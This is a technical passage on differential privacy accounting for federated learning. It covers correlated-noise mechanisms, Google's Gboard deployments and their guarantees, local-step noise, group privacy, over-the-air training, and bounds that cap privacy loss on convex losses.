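The spacing of Alice's participations makes no difference under independent noise, but it makes a large difference in the tree. If she takes part in rounds 1 and 2 of 2,048, the two updates share 11 of the 12 levels, and the sum is 2 + 11 × 4 = 46. If she takes part in rounds 1 and 1,025, they share only the top node, and the sum is 22 + 4 = 26. At z = 7, these sums give mu = 0.97 and 0.73. Kairouz and colleagues overlooked the shared nodes in the first published version of their analysis, and the corrected version is weaker for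 runs with many passes over the data.

The formula reproduces the guarantee that Google announced in February 2022 for its Spanish model, which McMahan and Thakurta believed to be the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal differential privacy guarantee. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones per round. Each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours, and so at most six times. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 313 rounds between two participations.

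In the worst case, the nine levels with blocks of up to 256 rounds contribute 9 × 6 = 54, because those blocks are shorter than the separation and each holds at most one participation. Two of the complete 512-round blocks can hold two participations each and another can hold one, which adds 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The complete block of 1,024 rounds can hold four, which adds 16. The server never finishes the larger blocks, so they add nothing. The total is 79, and mu = √79/7 = 1.27.

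Google reports its guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter rho equals mu²/2 for Gaussian noise. Here rho is 79/98 = 0.81, the figure in the announcement. To reach the same mu with independent noise, Google would have needed z = 1.9, and the noise in the final sum would have been 86C, compared with 17C for the basic tree.

### How long a phone must stay away

Google enforces the separation with a timer on each phone, which blocks the phone from training the same model again until it expires. In Spain, the 24-hour timer gave a separation of 313 rounds, about half of the 647 rounds that the population allows. Xu and colleagues raised the timer to 144 hours for a later Spanish model. The separation rose to 526 rounds, no phone took part more than three times in 1,900 rounds, and rho fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

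Training can stall if a long timer leaves too few phones eligible. Google changes timers in whole days because the number of available phones varies with the time of day. The separation also depends on how fast rounds finish, which nobody knows beforehand. The operator therefore designs the noise around an estimate and, as *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024) describes, calculates the privacy cost after training.

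A timer cannot help much when the population is small. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the minimum separation between a phone's participations cannot exceed 153 rounds, and each phone would participate about 20 times over 3,000 rounds.

Using more phones per round can strengthen privacy, even though each phone then takes part more often. Xu and colleagues compared 500 phones at a noise multiplier of z = 0.54 with 6,500 phones at z = 7. The noise in the average was about the same, and accuracy was similar or slightly better with the larger group. If the number of phones per round and z both double, each phone's number of participations, k, doubles too. Under independent noise, the privacy cost mu = √k/z then falls by a factor of √2. Two Brazilian runs by McMahan, Xu and Zhang, which used a newer form of correlated noise, showed a similar gain when going from 6,500 phones at z =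 8.7 to 12,000 phones at z = 16.1. The maximum number of times a phone could take part rose from one to two, but mu still fell from 0.21 to 0.17.

### Better patterns of cancellation

The tree is one way to correlate noise, and later mechanisms search for better ones. Let X be a table with one row per round that holds the sum of the clipped updates, and let A be the matrix that turns these rows into running sums. The designer splits A into a product of two matrices, L × R. The server adds independent noise Z, with standard deviation zC, to R × X and multiplies the result by L:

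L × (R × X + Z) = A × (X + R⁻¹ × Z)

On the right-hand side, each round's update receives its own row of R⁻¹ × Z, a mixture of fresh noise and earlier noise with the sign reversed. If R has no negative entries, the privacy cost is

mu = (greatest possible length of R × u) / z

where u is a column with a 1 for every round in which the phone takes part and a 0 for the others. Independent noise is the case where R leaves X unchanged. The length of u is then √k, which gives back the rule from before. In the tree, R lists the blocks.

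A banded mechanism uses an R whose nonzero entries all lie close to the diagonal. If a phone waits more rounds than the band's width between participations, those participations don't overlap, and the privacy cost grows only with √k, where k is the number of times the phone participates. When Google replaced the tree with a banded mechanism in one production model and kept the other settings, rho fell from 0.52 to 0.24. The designer must fix the band and the number of rounds in advance, and the server must store several hundred noise vectors, each as large as the model.

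McMahan, Xu and Zhang adapted a mechanism called BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz), in which the server keeps only four running buffers of past noise. In each round it draws fresh noise and subtracts a weighted sum of the buffers. Then it shrinks each buffer by a fixed factor and adds the noise it has just used. Eight numbers describe the mechanism, and it can run for longer than planned.

They compared the mechanisms on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with six participations per user, 342 rounds apart.

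| Mechanism | Correct next words at epsilon = 2 | At epsilon = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, most accurate version | 22.54% | 24.47% |
| Banded | 23.21% | 24.86% |
| BLT, four buffers | 23.13% | 24.83% |

On the same benchmark, *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) reports 25.43% without privacy. Most of the remaining loss at epsilon = 2 comes from the privacy requirement itself, and a better mechanism recovers only part of it.

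### What the deployed models guarantee

The models below predict the next word or re-rank candidate words while someone types. The values of mu follow from the published rho.

| Model | Rounds | Phones per round | Least separation in rounds | Most participations | rho | mu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2022 | 2,000 | 6,500 | 313 | 6 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Spain, 2023 | 1,900 | 6,500 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
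| United States, 2023 | 2,800 | 6,500 | 371 | 7 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| Portugal, 2023 | 530 | 6,500 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Brazil, 2023 | 3,600 | 6,500 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Brazil, 2024, BLT | 2,000 | 6,500 | no phone returned | 1 | 0.022 | 0.21 |
| Brazil, 2024, BLT, larger rounds | 2,000 | 12,000 | 1,181 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| English, 2026, trusted hardware | 5,000 | 6,500 | 1,822 | 3 | 0.232 | 0.68 |

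The 2023 Portuguese model trained for about a seventh as many rounds as the Brazilian one but has twice the mu. Google estimates 0.83 million phones for Portugal and 16.6 million for Brazil, so the Portuguese phones took part again far sooner. Under the bound for Portugal, an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms can detect a phone's participation at most 61% of the time. For Brazil in 2024, the limit is about 7 or 8%.

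These guarantees reduce accuracy only slightly. The 2023 Spanish model's suggestions were 0.48% more accurate than the 2022 model's. The 2023 Brazilian model was 0.29% more accurate than the non-private neural network it replaced. In American English, accuracy rose by 0.11%, but people picked the suggestions 0.39% less often. In Germany, accuracy rose by 12.49% over an old model that only counted word sequences.

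Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, count more than 30 privately trained models, with epsilon between 0.994 and 13.69 at delta = 10⁻¹⁰. They call an epsilon of 10 reasonable and an epsilon of 1 strong. At that delta, an epsilon of 10 corresponds to a mu of about 1.5, which is above the level Dong and colleagues regard as borderline. By May 2025, Google had replaced every federated language model in Gboard with one that has a differential privacy guarantee. Some of these guarantees are still weak, such as epsilon = 11.58 for the Spanish model for Mexico.

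Each guarantee applies to a phone, so someone who uses two phones has weaker protection. It doesn't include the privacy cost of tuning the settings or choosing which version to launch. It also covers only one training run. A phone's privacy cost grows as it helps train more models, because rho adds up across runs. A Spanish phone that took part as often as allowed in both next-word models in the table and in the 2023 word-ranking model (rho = 0.89) would have a combined rho of 2.05, or a mu of 2.0.

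### Who sees the intermediate models

Since phones receive every intermediate model, the privacy guarantee has to hold against an observer who sees the model after every round. Xu and colleagues state that theirs does, because it applies to the whole sequence of noisy updates. Unlike bounds that assume an attacker sees only the final model, it doesn't rely on keeping the intermediate models hidden.

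The guarantee relies on Google to add the noise correctly on its own server. Xu and colleagues also trained a Spanish and an American English model with secure aggregation, which slowed training noticeably, but the server still saw each round's sum before adding noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice at the time as either adding excessive noise on every phone or assuming an honest operator. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) lists verifying server-side guarantees among the main unsolved problems.

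### Training inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that hides its memory from the machine's operator and lets outsiders verify which program it is running. Google first used it in Gboard to count words missing from the dictionary. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes that system, whose server software outsiders can inspect. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, extended the approach to statistics about how people use generative AI. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still called model training in such hardware a promising frontier. Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Google now trains Gboard models this way.

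In the new system, the phone no longer computes an update. It encrypts its training data and uploads it once, with a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. A key service, itself inside trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. The policy and the programs go into a public log, so outsiders can check that the code adds the promised noise. The operator receives only the results that the programs release. Because the raw data leaves the phone, its protection depends on the encryption and the trusted hardware.

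Because all uploads are present before training starts, the program can schedule them in strict rotation. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 per round, a phone returns after about 1,800 rounds, so it takes part at most three times in 5,000 rounds. Under the old system and its 144-hour timer, a phone could take part eight times in the same number of rounds, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. To reach rho = 0.232, the old system would need z = 9.54, while the new one needs z = 5.16.

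Google tested the result on groups of 3.5 million phones. The best model from the new system had rho = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in production. People typed as fast as before and corrected as many words. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The Japanese model, which had reached 8.5 million phones in 38 days, used 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days.

Repeating a round after its result has been released would publish a second result from the same data with fresh noise, giving an observer more information about that data. To prevent this after a crash, the key service records the last release, and the trusted environment that takes over will not restart training from any earlier point.

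The operator can still see which encrypted uploads each round uses, so Daly and colleagues claim no privacy amplification by sampling. They propose to hide the selection by verifiably shuffling the uploads or by loading more than the program uses. They also acknowledge known weaknesses in current trusted hardware, including side channels, which indirectly leak information about a computation.

The phones no longer need the intermediate models, and the program controls how often one is released. An operator could publish only the last, and then everyone outside the hardware would see only what the final-model-only observer sees. Daly and colleagues' accounting does not take advantage of this and still adds privacy loss for every participation.

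## Sample-level noise in local training, where cost grows with rounds and local steps

Google's keyboard system hides each phone's entire contribution and relies on Google's server or trusted hardware to add the noise. Hospitals or banks that train a model together each hold records on thousands of people, so they often care more about hiding one person's record than about hiding the institution. They also may not want the server to see exact updates. A common design therefore protects individual records and has each participant add noise at every gradient step, before anything leaves its computers.

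### Clipping and noise at every local step

Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2021) analysed this design in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*. In each round, the server sends the model to a random fraction q of the N users. Each selected user then takes K local steps. In each step, the user draws a random batch of b of its R records, computes one gradient per record and clips each gradient to norm at most C. It then averages the gradients, adds Gaussian noise and uses the result to update its local model. After K steps, it sends its update to the server.

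Replacing one record can move the average by at most 2C/b. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 2zC/b, so replacement is already included in z here and mu doesn't need to be doubled.

When users' data differ a lot, each local copy of the model drifts towards the one that suits its own user. The paper's algorithm, DP-SCAFFOLD, corrects for this. Each user stores the average direction of its recent steps, the server stores the average over all users, and every local step includes the difference between the two. The correction adds no privacy loss because users compute it from noisy gradients that the privacy accounting already includes.

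### Why the noise grows with the square root of T × K

The accounting treats every noisy gradient as a separate release, although the server sees only the total of K steps. T rounds therefore count as T × K releases. If each batch is a secret random share s = b/R of the user's records, and z is large, the cost to one record against the server is approximately

mu = s × √(T × K) / z

To keep mu fixed, z has to grow with √(T × K). Noble and colleagues prove the same scaling for epsilon, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose Alice's phone holds 500 records, uses 50 per batch and takes part in 100 rounds, with a target of mu = 0.1 per record.

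| Local steps K | Releases T × K | Noise multiplier z | Noise in each averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.4C |
| 5 | 500 | 22.4 | 0.9C |
| 20 | 2,000 | 44.7 | 1.8C |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 4C |

Privacy accounting that counts every local step isn't necessarily too pessimistic, even when nobody sees the individual steps. If a record pushes the model the same way at every step, the uploaded total reveals as much about that record as the K separate steps would, as with hidden rounds.

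More noise per step does not necessarily make the model worse. For convex losses, the privacy part of the error bound is proportional to √d/(epsilon × N × R), where d is the number of model parameters. It does not depend on K, and it depends on T only through a logarithm. The noise in each step grows with √(T × K), but averaging over T × K steps reduces its effect by the same factor. The bound assumes that no gradient is longer than C, so it does not include any accuracy lost to clipping.

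In practice the choice of K matters a great deal. Noble and colleagues fixed epsilon at 3 on synthetic data with ten classes, and calculated how many rounds each K allowed. These results are for z = 10:

| Local steps K | Rounds allowed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 27.4% |
| 5 | 488 | 45.5% |
| 10 | 428 | 43.5% |
| 20 | 324 | 42.5% |
| 40 | 72 | 21.8% |

With one local step the model learns too slowly, and with 40 the privacy budget runs out too soon. The round limits don't follow the √(T × K) law. Under that law, going from one step to five should cut the allowed rounds to a fifth, and raising z from 10 to 160 should allow 256 times as many. At K = 1, that increase in z raised the limit only from 542 rounds to 546. The limits depart from the law because the formula for random sampling is an upper bound, with terms that remain however much noise the users add. At these settings,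 the remaining terms for sampling users alone bring epsilon to about 3 after some 550 rounds. A tighter calculation would have allowed far more rounds at high noise.

### What the server learns and what outsiders learn

Only a user's own noise protects her from the server, while other users' noise and the secrecy of her participation also protect her from outsiders. Noble and colleagues calculate that epsilon is larger against the server than against outsiders by a factor of √(N/q), which is about 22 with 100 users and q = 0.2. Their main comparisons use an epsilon between 7.2 and 13 against outsiders, which leaves practically no guarantee against the server.

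Noble and colleagues point out that the outsider's guarantee also covers someone who sees the global model after every round, because the analysis uses composition.

The discount for other users' noise is sound with one local step (K = 1), because the noisy gradients then add up. For larger K, the proof appears to have a gap. Alice's second gradient depends on her own copy of the model, to which only her own noise has been added. If one record shifts that copy, the gradients of all her other records can change in the next step. Other users' noise is added only when the server averages the finished updates, but the proof treats each of the K steps as if everyone's noise protected it. The guarantee against the server doesn't use this discount, so the problem doesn't affect it.

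### Where the factor K comes from

In *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared adding noise in every local step with adding it once per round. They use the name Fed-SDP for user-level methods such as DP-FedAvg. Their own method, Fed-CDP, clips each record's gradient and adds noise in every local step. They calculated epsilon for 100 rounds on handwritten digits, with z = 6 and delta = 0.00001.

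| Method | Epsilon with 1 local step | Epsilon with 100 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fed-CDP | 0.0845 | 0.8227 |
| Fed-SDP | 0.8536 | 0.8536 |

Taking 100 times as many local steps raises Fed-CDP's epsilon by a factor of 9.7, close to the factor of 10 that square-root growth predicts. Fed-SDP's epsilon doesn't change, because Fed-SDP clips the whole update. At 100 steps the two epsilons are close, but Fed-CDP's applies to one image, while Fed-SDP's applies to all of a user's data.

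Fed-CDP protects against an attacker who can read gradients inside the device during training, while Fed-SDP does not. Such an attacker starts from a random image and adjusts it until its gradient matches the stolen one. This attack rebuilt a digit almost perfectly in seven attempts against Fed-SDP, just as it did with no privacy protection, but still failed after 300 attempts against Fed-CDP. However, Fed-CDP clips every record's gradient, which made a local step about three times slower.

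FedPower, an algorithm from Tran, Milanova and Patterson (2026), in *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization*, helps to separate the choice of whom to protect from the choice of where to add noise. It lets a few institutions fine-tune a language model together. Each trains two thin matrices whose product is the change to one of the model's large weight matrices. A trusted server multiplies them out, clips each institution's change to length C, averages the results and adds noise as it splits the average back into thin matrices. Tran and colleagues prove two theorems about this one algorithm:

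to hide one record: z ≥ c × q × s × √(T × log(1/delta)) / epsilon

to hide one institution: z ≥ c × q × √(T × log(1/delta)) / epsilon

Here c is a constant, q is the chance that the server picks an institution in a given round, and s is the chance that a record enters a given batch. The local steps appear in neither formula. The formulas differ only in s, because an institution takes part whichever records it draws. If s is 0.01, hiding an institution takes a hundred times as much noise as hiding a record.

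The record-level theorem understates the privacy loss because its proof counts one batch per round, although each institution draws one for every local step. With s = 0.01 and 20 steps, a record has an 18% chance of entering at least one batch, and it can then influence the whole update. Replacing s with that probability would account for the local steps. The probability can't exceed 1, and if it reaches 1, the privacy loss for a record is as large as for the whole institution.

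The table compares these results, leaving out logarithms and constants. For Fed-CDP, s is the share of all users' records that one step uses.

| Method | When the noise goes in | What it hides | z needed for a fixed epsilon grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noble and colleagues, against the server | every local step | one record | s × √(T × K) |
| Noble and colleagues, against outsiders | every local step | one record | s × √(T × K × q/N) |
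| Fed-CDP | every local step | one record | s × √(T × K) |
| Fed-SDP | once per round | one user | q × √T |
| FedPower | once per round | one record | q × s × √T, as published |
| FedPower | once per round | one institution | q × √T |

Every row grows with √T because every round is a new release, even when the guarantee covers a whole user. The factor √K appears only where users add noise at every local step. Sample-level methods usually do this because clipping a record's gradient limits its influence on one step but not on the whole round. FedPower shows that a sample-level guarantee can avoid the √K if the server clips whole updates, as users do in DP-FedAvg.

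Tran and colleagues tested only the record-level guarantee, with six institutions, 200 rounds and q = 0.5. Average accuracy on language-understanding tasks was 89.5% without noise, 87.1% at epsilon = 9 and 85.2% at epsilon = 3.

### A base station that hears every upload

In some wireless systems, the noise comes from the radio link. All devices transmit their gradients simultaneously as analogue signals, which add up in the air, so the base station receives their sum plus noise. Liu and Simeone (2020), in *Privacy For Free*, asked how far this natural noise can replace artificial noise. Their guarantee is sample-level and protects against a base station that runs the training correctly but tries to learn about people's data from the signals it receives.

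Suppose replacing one record can move the signal that arrives in round t by at most a_t, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ. The round then costs a_t/σ, and by the composition rule the total is

mu = √(a_1² + a_2² + … + a_T²) / σ

This agrees with Liu and Simeone's finding that the privacy level depends on a weighted sum of the inverse noise power over the rounds. The sum grows with each round because the station keeps every signal it has received. At mu = 0.1 per round, 400 rounds give mu = 2. To finish at mu = 1 instead, the devices would have to halve the strength of their signals, which means transmitting at a quarter of the power.

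When the link is noisy enough, devices can transmit at full power and still meet their privacy target, so privacy doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. On a clearer link, Liu and Simeone show that lowering the power is generally better than using some of it to send artificial noise. They also adjust the power from round to round, because noise in early rounds harms the final model less than noise in later ones. This works better than constant power, much as saving privacy budget for later rounds helps in ordinary federated learning.

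How much privacy channel noise provides depends on the station's equipment. A station with one antenna can't separate one device's signal from the sum. *Differentially Private Over-the-Air Federated Learning Over MIMO Fading Channels* (Liu, Yan and Zhang, 2023) studies a station with several antennas, each of which receives a different mixture of the devices' signals. The station can combine the mixtures one way to get the average gradient and another way to isolate Alice's gradient. Channel noise alone then can't meet strict privacy requirements, so the devices have to add their own noise.

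Their guarantee is also sample-level and covers everything the station learns about a device over T rounds. They write the privacy loss as a sum with one term per round, each conditioned on the earlier signals. They also assume that the station knows the channels exactly and that the channels stay constant throughout training, which makes it easier for the station to exploit the repetition.

### From one record to one person

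These sample-level guarantees hide a single record, but Alice may have hundreds. Changing k of her records one at a time moves each noisy gradient up to k times as far as changing one, while the noise stays the same. So if a procedure has a cost of mu per record, its cost for a person with k records is at most

mu for the person = k × mu

Dong and colleagues prove that if a procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter mu for each record, it satisfies it with parameter k × mu for a person with k records. A mu of 0.1 per record, which is very strong protection, becomes 50 for someone with 500 records, which is practically no protection. Guaranteeing mu = 1 for that person would require mu = 0.002 per record.

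The bound from the group rule reflects a real privacy cost. In the earlier example with 20 local steps, Alice had 500 records, batches of 50 and noise of 1.8C in each averaged gradient. Changing all her records can move the average by 2C, so each step has a privacy cost of about 2/1.8, or 1.1. Over 2,000 steps the total is 1.1 × √2,000, or about 50, which matches the group rule.

Noble and colleagues adapt their algorithm to user-level privacy by making the noise R times larger, where R is the number of records per user. Part of the increase is needed because changing one user's data can change a whole batch. The rest is needed because sampling records no longer strengthens privacy when every batch contains some of the protected user's data. In their synthetic experiments, R was 5,000.

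The rule also undermines a claim about Fed-CDP. Wei, Liu and colleagues report its epsilon of 0.8227 as a guarantee for whole users too, but they calculated it for datasets that differ in one image, and each user in that test had 500 images. The approximate formula for random sampling gives a privacy loss of about mu = 0.17 per image, or about 84 per user.

Group privacy is harsher still in terms of epsilon and delta. If a procedure is (epsilon, delta)-private for one record, then for k records it is private with

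epsilon for the group = k × epsilon

delta for the group = k × e^((k − 1) × epsilon) × delta

With epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.00001 per record, a person with ten records gets epsilon = 10 and delta = 0.81, which is meaningless because delta is supposed to be a tiny probability. Holding delta at 0.00001 makes epsilon grow instead. For 100,000 noisy steps with a 1% sampling rate and z = 5, *Uldp-FL* (Kato, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports an epsilon of 2.85 for one record and 2,100 for 32. Much of that increase comes from looseness in the conversion from record-level to user-level privacy. The same run has a mu of about 0.64 for one record and 20 for 32, which corresponds to an epsilon of roughly 300 for 32 records, still too high to protect that person.

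The group rule allows for the worst case, in which all of Alice's records push the model hard in the same unusual direction. If people's data are similar, less noise is enough. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (Levy, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that averaging many samples per person brings people's averages close together. Its method privately finds a narrow range that contains most of these averages, then clips each person's average to it, so the noise only has to scale with the width of that range.

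The error due to privacy then falls with the square root of the number of samples per person, whereas under the plain group rule extra samples don't reduce it. The error is inversely proportional to the number of people, so recruiting more people helps more than collecting more samples from each. These gains shrink as people's data become less alike. Composition still applies, so the error grows with the square root of the number of queries on the data, such as the gradients in training.

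### People with records in several institutions

Clipping whole updates protects a person whose data sit on one phone. It doesn't work as well when the participants are institutions, because one person may have cards from several banks or records at several hospitals. Kato and colleagues designed Uldp-FL for this case. It requires the institutions to have already matched their records, so that they share an identifier for each person.

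They find two simple solutions poor. The first clips each institution's whole update to C. Since Alice may have records at every institution, she can influence all the updates, so the noise has to cover C times the number of institutions. With only a few updates to average, that noise hurts accuracy badly. The second caps the number of records per person and applies the group rule to a record-level guarantee, which leads to the enormous epsilons above.

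Their own method, which the 2023 preprint of *ULDP-FL* sets out in detail, limits each person's influence directly. Every institution trains a separate copy of the model for each person, using only that person's records. It clips the resulting update to C times a weight. Alice's weights add up to 1 across all institutions, so with four banks and equal weights each bank clips her update to C/4, and together they can't move the sum by more than C. Each institution adds a share of the noise, and secure aggregation shows the server only the total. The cost is

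mu = √T / z

Mu does not depend on the number of local steps or the number of Alice's records, but it grows with the number of rounds. With z = 5, the value Kato and colleagues used in their experiments, mu is 1 after 25 rounds and 2 after 100.

The method takes much more computation, because an institution with 10,000 customers has to run local training 10,000 times per round, but communication stays the same. Equal weights also waste some of Alice's influence if nearly all her records are at one bank. Weights in proportion to her records work better, especially with many institutions and uneven data, but the number of records someone has at each bank is itself private. Kato and colleagues therefore built a protocol that uses encryption to apply these weights without revealing the counts to the server or other institutions.

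In tests on credit card fraud and medical data, the method gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and user-level epsilon than either simple solution. It learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than training without privacy. When each person had few records, the group rule sometimes gave a more accurate model, because a separate update based on a handful of records is a poor estimate of how the model should change, but the group rule's epsilon was far larger.

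## Noisy gradient descent on convex losses, where cost stops growing after a burn-in

In DP-FedAvg, Google's keyboard training and noisy local steps, Alice's privacy loss grows with every round she joins, and hiding the earlier models isn't enough on its own to change that. Her privacy loss can stop growing if training also pulls different models together or keeps them within a bounded region, because noise from later rounds can then mask her earlier updates.

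### Later noise covers earlier data

A training step is non-expansive if it never moves two different starting models further apart, noise aside. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, asked what happens when two runs start a distance d apart and then go through the same T non-expansive steps. Each step adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate, and the observer sees only the last model. They proved a Rényi cost of at most alpha × d²/(2Ts²), which is the cost of a single Gaussian release with

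mu = d / (s × √T)

This is obvious if the steps only add noise, because the gap is still d and the noise has grown to s√T. It is less obvious for other steps, since a step that shrinks the model also shrinks the noise already in it. Feldman and colleagues showed that steps that only add noise are the worst case.

The proof uses shifted divergence, which is the Rényi divergence between the two runs after moving every outcome of one run by up to a distance r to make the runs as similar as possible. The two models start d apart, so the shifted divergence with r = d is zero. A non-expansive step can't increase it. When a step adds noise, r can shrink by any amount a, which adds at most alpha × a²/(2s²) to the divergence. By the end r has to be zero, and shrinking it by d/T at each of the T steps gives the smallest bound on the total, alpha × d²/(2Ts²).

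This helps people whose data came early. Suppose training goes through 1,000 records one at a time, and the noise in each step equals the most that one record can shift the model. The last record has mu = 1. Noise from all 1,000 steps hides the first record, so its mu is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. Unlike amplification by sampling, this works even if everyone knows the order. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) gives the general rule that publishing only the model k steps later divides a step's privacy loss by about k.

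The last record gains no extra privacy because no noisy steps follow it, so Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing on public data. The noise from those final steps then helps hide every private record. With m public records, the error from the noise falls by a factor of √m.

If training passes over the same data many times, however, the benefit mostly disappears, because each record is used repeatedly. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, note that the guarantee is then about the same as the one from composition with sampling. They looked for a bound that holds for any number of passes.

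### Strongly convex losses forget old updates

A loss is convex if it is bowl-shaped, possibly with flat stretches. It is strongly convex if it also curves upwards by at least some amount h in every direction. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the model makes a convex loss strongly convex. On a strongly convex loss, a small gradient step multiplies the distance between any two models by at most a factor c below 1, so the effect of an old update shrinks a little in every round.

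Chourasia and colleagues studied gradient descent that uses all n records in every step. For step size η and noise of standard deviation σ√(2η) per step, they proved that the Rényi cost after T steps is at most

alpha × S² / (h × σ² × n²) × (1 − e^(−hηT/2))

where S is the most that one record can change the sum of the gradients. The last factor approaches 1, so the bound is convergent. To prove it, they treated training as a continuous random motion and showed that the more privacy loss has built up, the more slowly it grows. With h = 1 and η = 0.02, two of the values in their illustration, the cost never exceeds what composition charges for 200 steps. They also constructed a case in which the true cost is at least a quarter of the bound at every step.

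Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, later found the exact worst case. Let Delta, the one-user shift, be the furthest that one person's data can move the model in one round, and let s be the noise per coordinate. In the worst case, each round multiplies the model by c and then adds noise, and one of the two runs also moves by Delta in a fixed direction. After many rounds the gap between the averages of the two runs settles at Delta/(1 − c), and the noise settles at s/√(1 − c²). The ratio is

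mu = (Delta / s) × √((1 + c) / (1 − c))

With c = 0.99, the square root is 14.1, so training forever has the same privacy loss as 199 rounds under composition. With c = 0.9999, the equivalent is 19,999 rounds. The burn-in gets longer and the cap gets higher as the loss function comes closer to having flat stretches.

Bok and colleagues tested their bounds on logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, classifying handwritten digits. They trained by cycling through the data in fixed batches. All epsilons below are for delta = 0.00001.

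| Passes over the data | Epsilon by composition | Epsilon by earlier Rényi bounds | Epsilon by Bok and colleagues | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.51 | 5.82 | 4.34 | 90.12% |
| 100 | 49.88 | 7.61 | 5.60 | 90.94% |
| 200 | 83.83 | 9.88 | 7.58 | 91.37% |

At 200 passes, composition gives a mu of about 9.4, which is almost no protection, while the new bound gives about 1.6 for the same training. The improvement comes entirely from better accounting, but 1.6 is still above the borderline level of 1 on Dong and colleagues' scale.

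Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, add noise only once, by tilting the loss in a random direction before training. They then run ordinary gradient descent and release only the last model. For strongly convex versions of models such as logistic regression, the part of their bound that depends on the number of steps shrinks geometrically as training continues, so training longer tightens the guarantee after a minimum number of steps.

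### A bounded domain in place of strong convexity

With a loss that is only convex, c can equal 1, and old updates may not fade. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that it was unclear whether the privacy loss should level off in this case. It seemed possible that a model trained for a long time could memorise its data.

They limited the distance the model can travel. In their setting, each of n records has a convex loss whose gradient is never longer than L. Training draws a random batch in every step, moves the model by a step of size η and adds noise with standard deviation ησ. It then projects the model onto a convex domain, which means replacing it with the nearest point in that domain if it has left. The domain diameter D is the greatest distance between any two points in it. They proved that the Rényi cost is at most a constant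 times

alpha × L² / (n² × σ²) × min(T, nD/(Lη))

The privacy loss grows in proportion to T, as under composition, until T reaches about nD/(Lη). One record shifts the model by about ηL/n per step on average, so nD/(Lη) is roughly the number of steps needed to move the model from one end of the domain to the other. After that, two runs whose data differ in one record are as far apart as the domain allows.

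The burn-in can be long. With 10,000 records, L = 1, η = 0.1 and D = 10, it is about a million steps. The batch size doesn't change this number, so with batches of 100 the burn-in takes about 10,000 passes over the data.

Altschuler and Talwar also proved a matching lower bound, using an example with two datasets. The domain is an interval of length D. In the first dataset every loss is zero, so the noise moves the model at random, and the model ends in the right half with probability one half. In the second, a single record pushes the model to the right whenever a batch includes it.

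The proof that this second walk usually ends in the right half compares it with a walk that starts at the far left end 0.75 × nD/(Lη) steps before the finish. The pushes add up to three quarters of D by the end, which takes even this walk well past the middle. An attacker can therefore tell the datasets apart by checking which half the model is in, so no better analysis could remove the growth during burn-in or lower the cap far below this order.

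The two bounds match only up to a constant, and the lower bound's constant, which was not optimized, is one ten-millionth. The result therefore shows how the privacy loss depends on T, D and n, but it gives no usable value of epsilon.

### Deriving the cap

Bok and colleagues' method gives a bound with an explicit constant. The proof compares two runs of federated training, one with Alice and one without. In each round the server applies an update rule to the model, adds noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate and projects the result onto the domain. The two runs' update rules are both non-expansive, and at any given model they differ by at most Delta.

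The two runs' models are at most D apart k rounds before the end, whatever happened earlier, because both are inside the domain. A hypothetical third run starts at that round from the model of the run without Alice and finishes exactly at the final model of the run with her. It uses the same noise draws as the run with Alice. In each round it follows the update rule without Alice, then moves some distance towards the updated model of the run with her.

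Consider the gap between the third run and the run with Alice. It is at most D at first. A non-expansive round doesn't widen it, Alice's data widen it by at most Delta, and a jump of length a narrows it by a. To close the gap in k rounds, the jumps must therefore add up to

D + k × Delta

Each jump has a privacy cost. The third run and the run without Alice follow the same rule apart from the jumps, and a jump of length a under noise s costs at most mu = a/s. The costs add as squares, so the jumps should all be equal, each of length (D + k × Delta)/k. Because the third run ends where the run with Alice ends, the cost of all k jumps also limits how well anyone can tell the two real runs apart:

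mu² ≤ (D + k × Delta)² / (k × s²) = (D²/k + 2 × D × Delta + k × Delta²) / s²

Looking back further spreads D over more rounds but lets in more of Alice's updates. The best choice is k = D/Delta, where the first and last terms are equal and the total becomes

mu² ≤ 4 × D × Delta / s²

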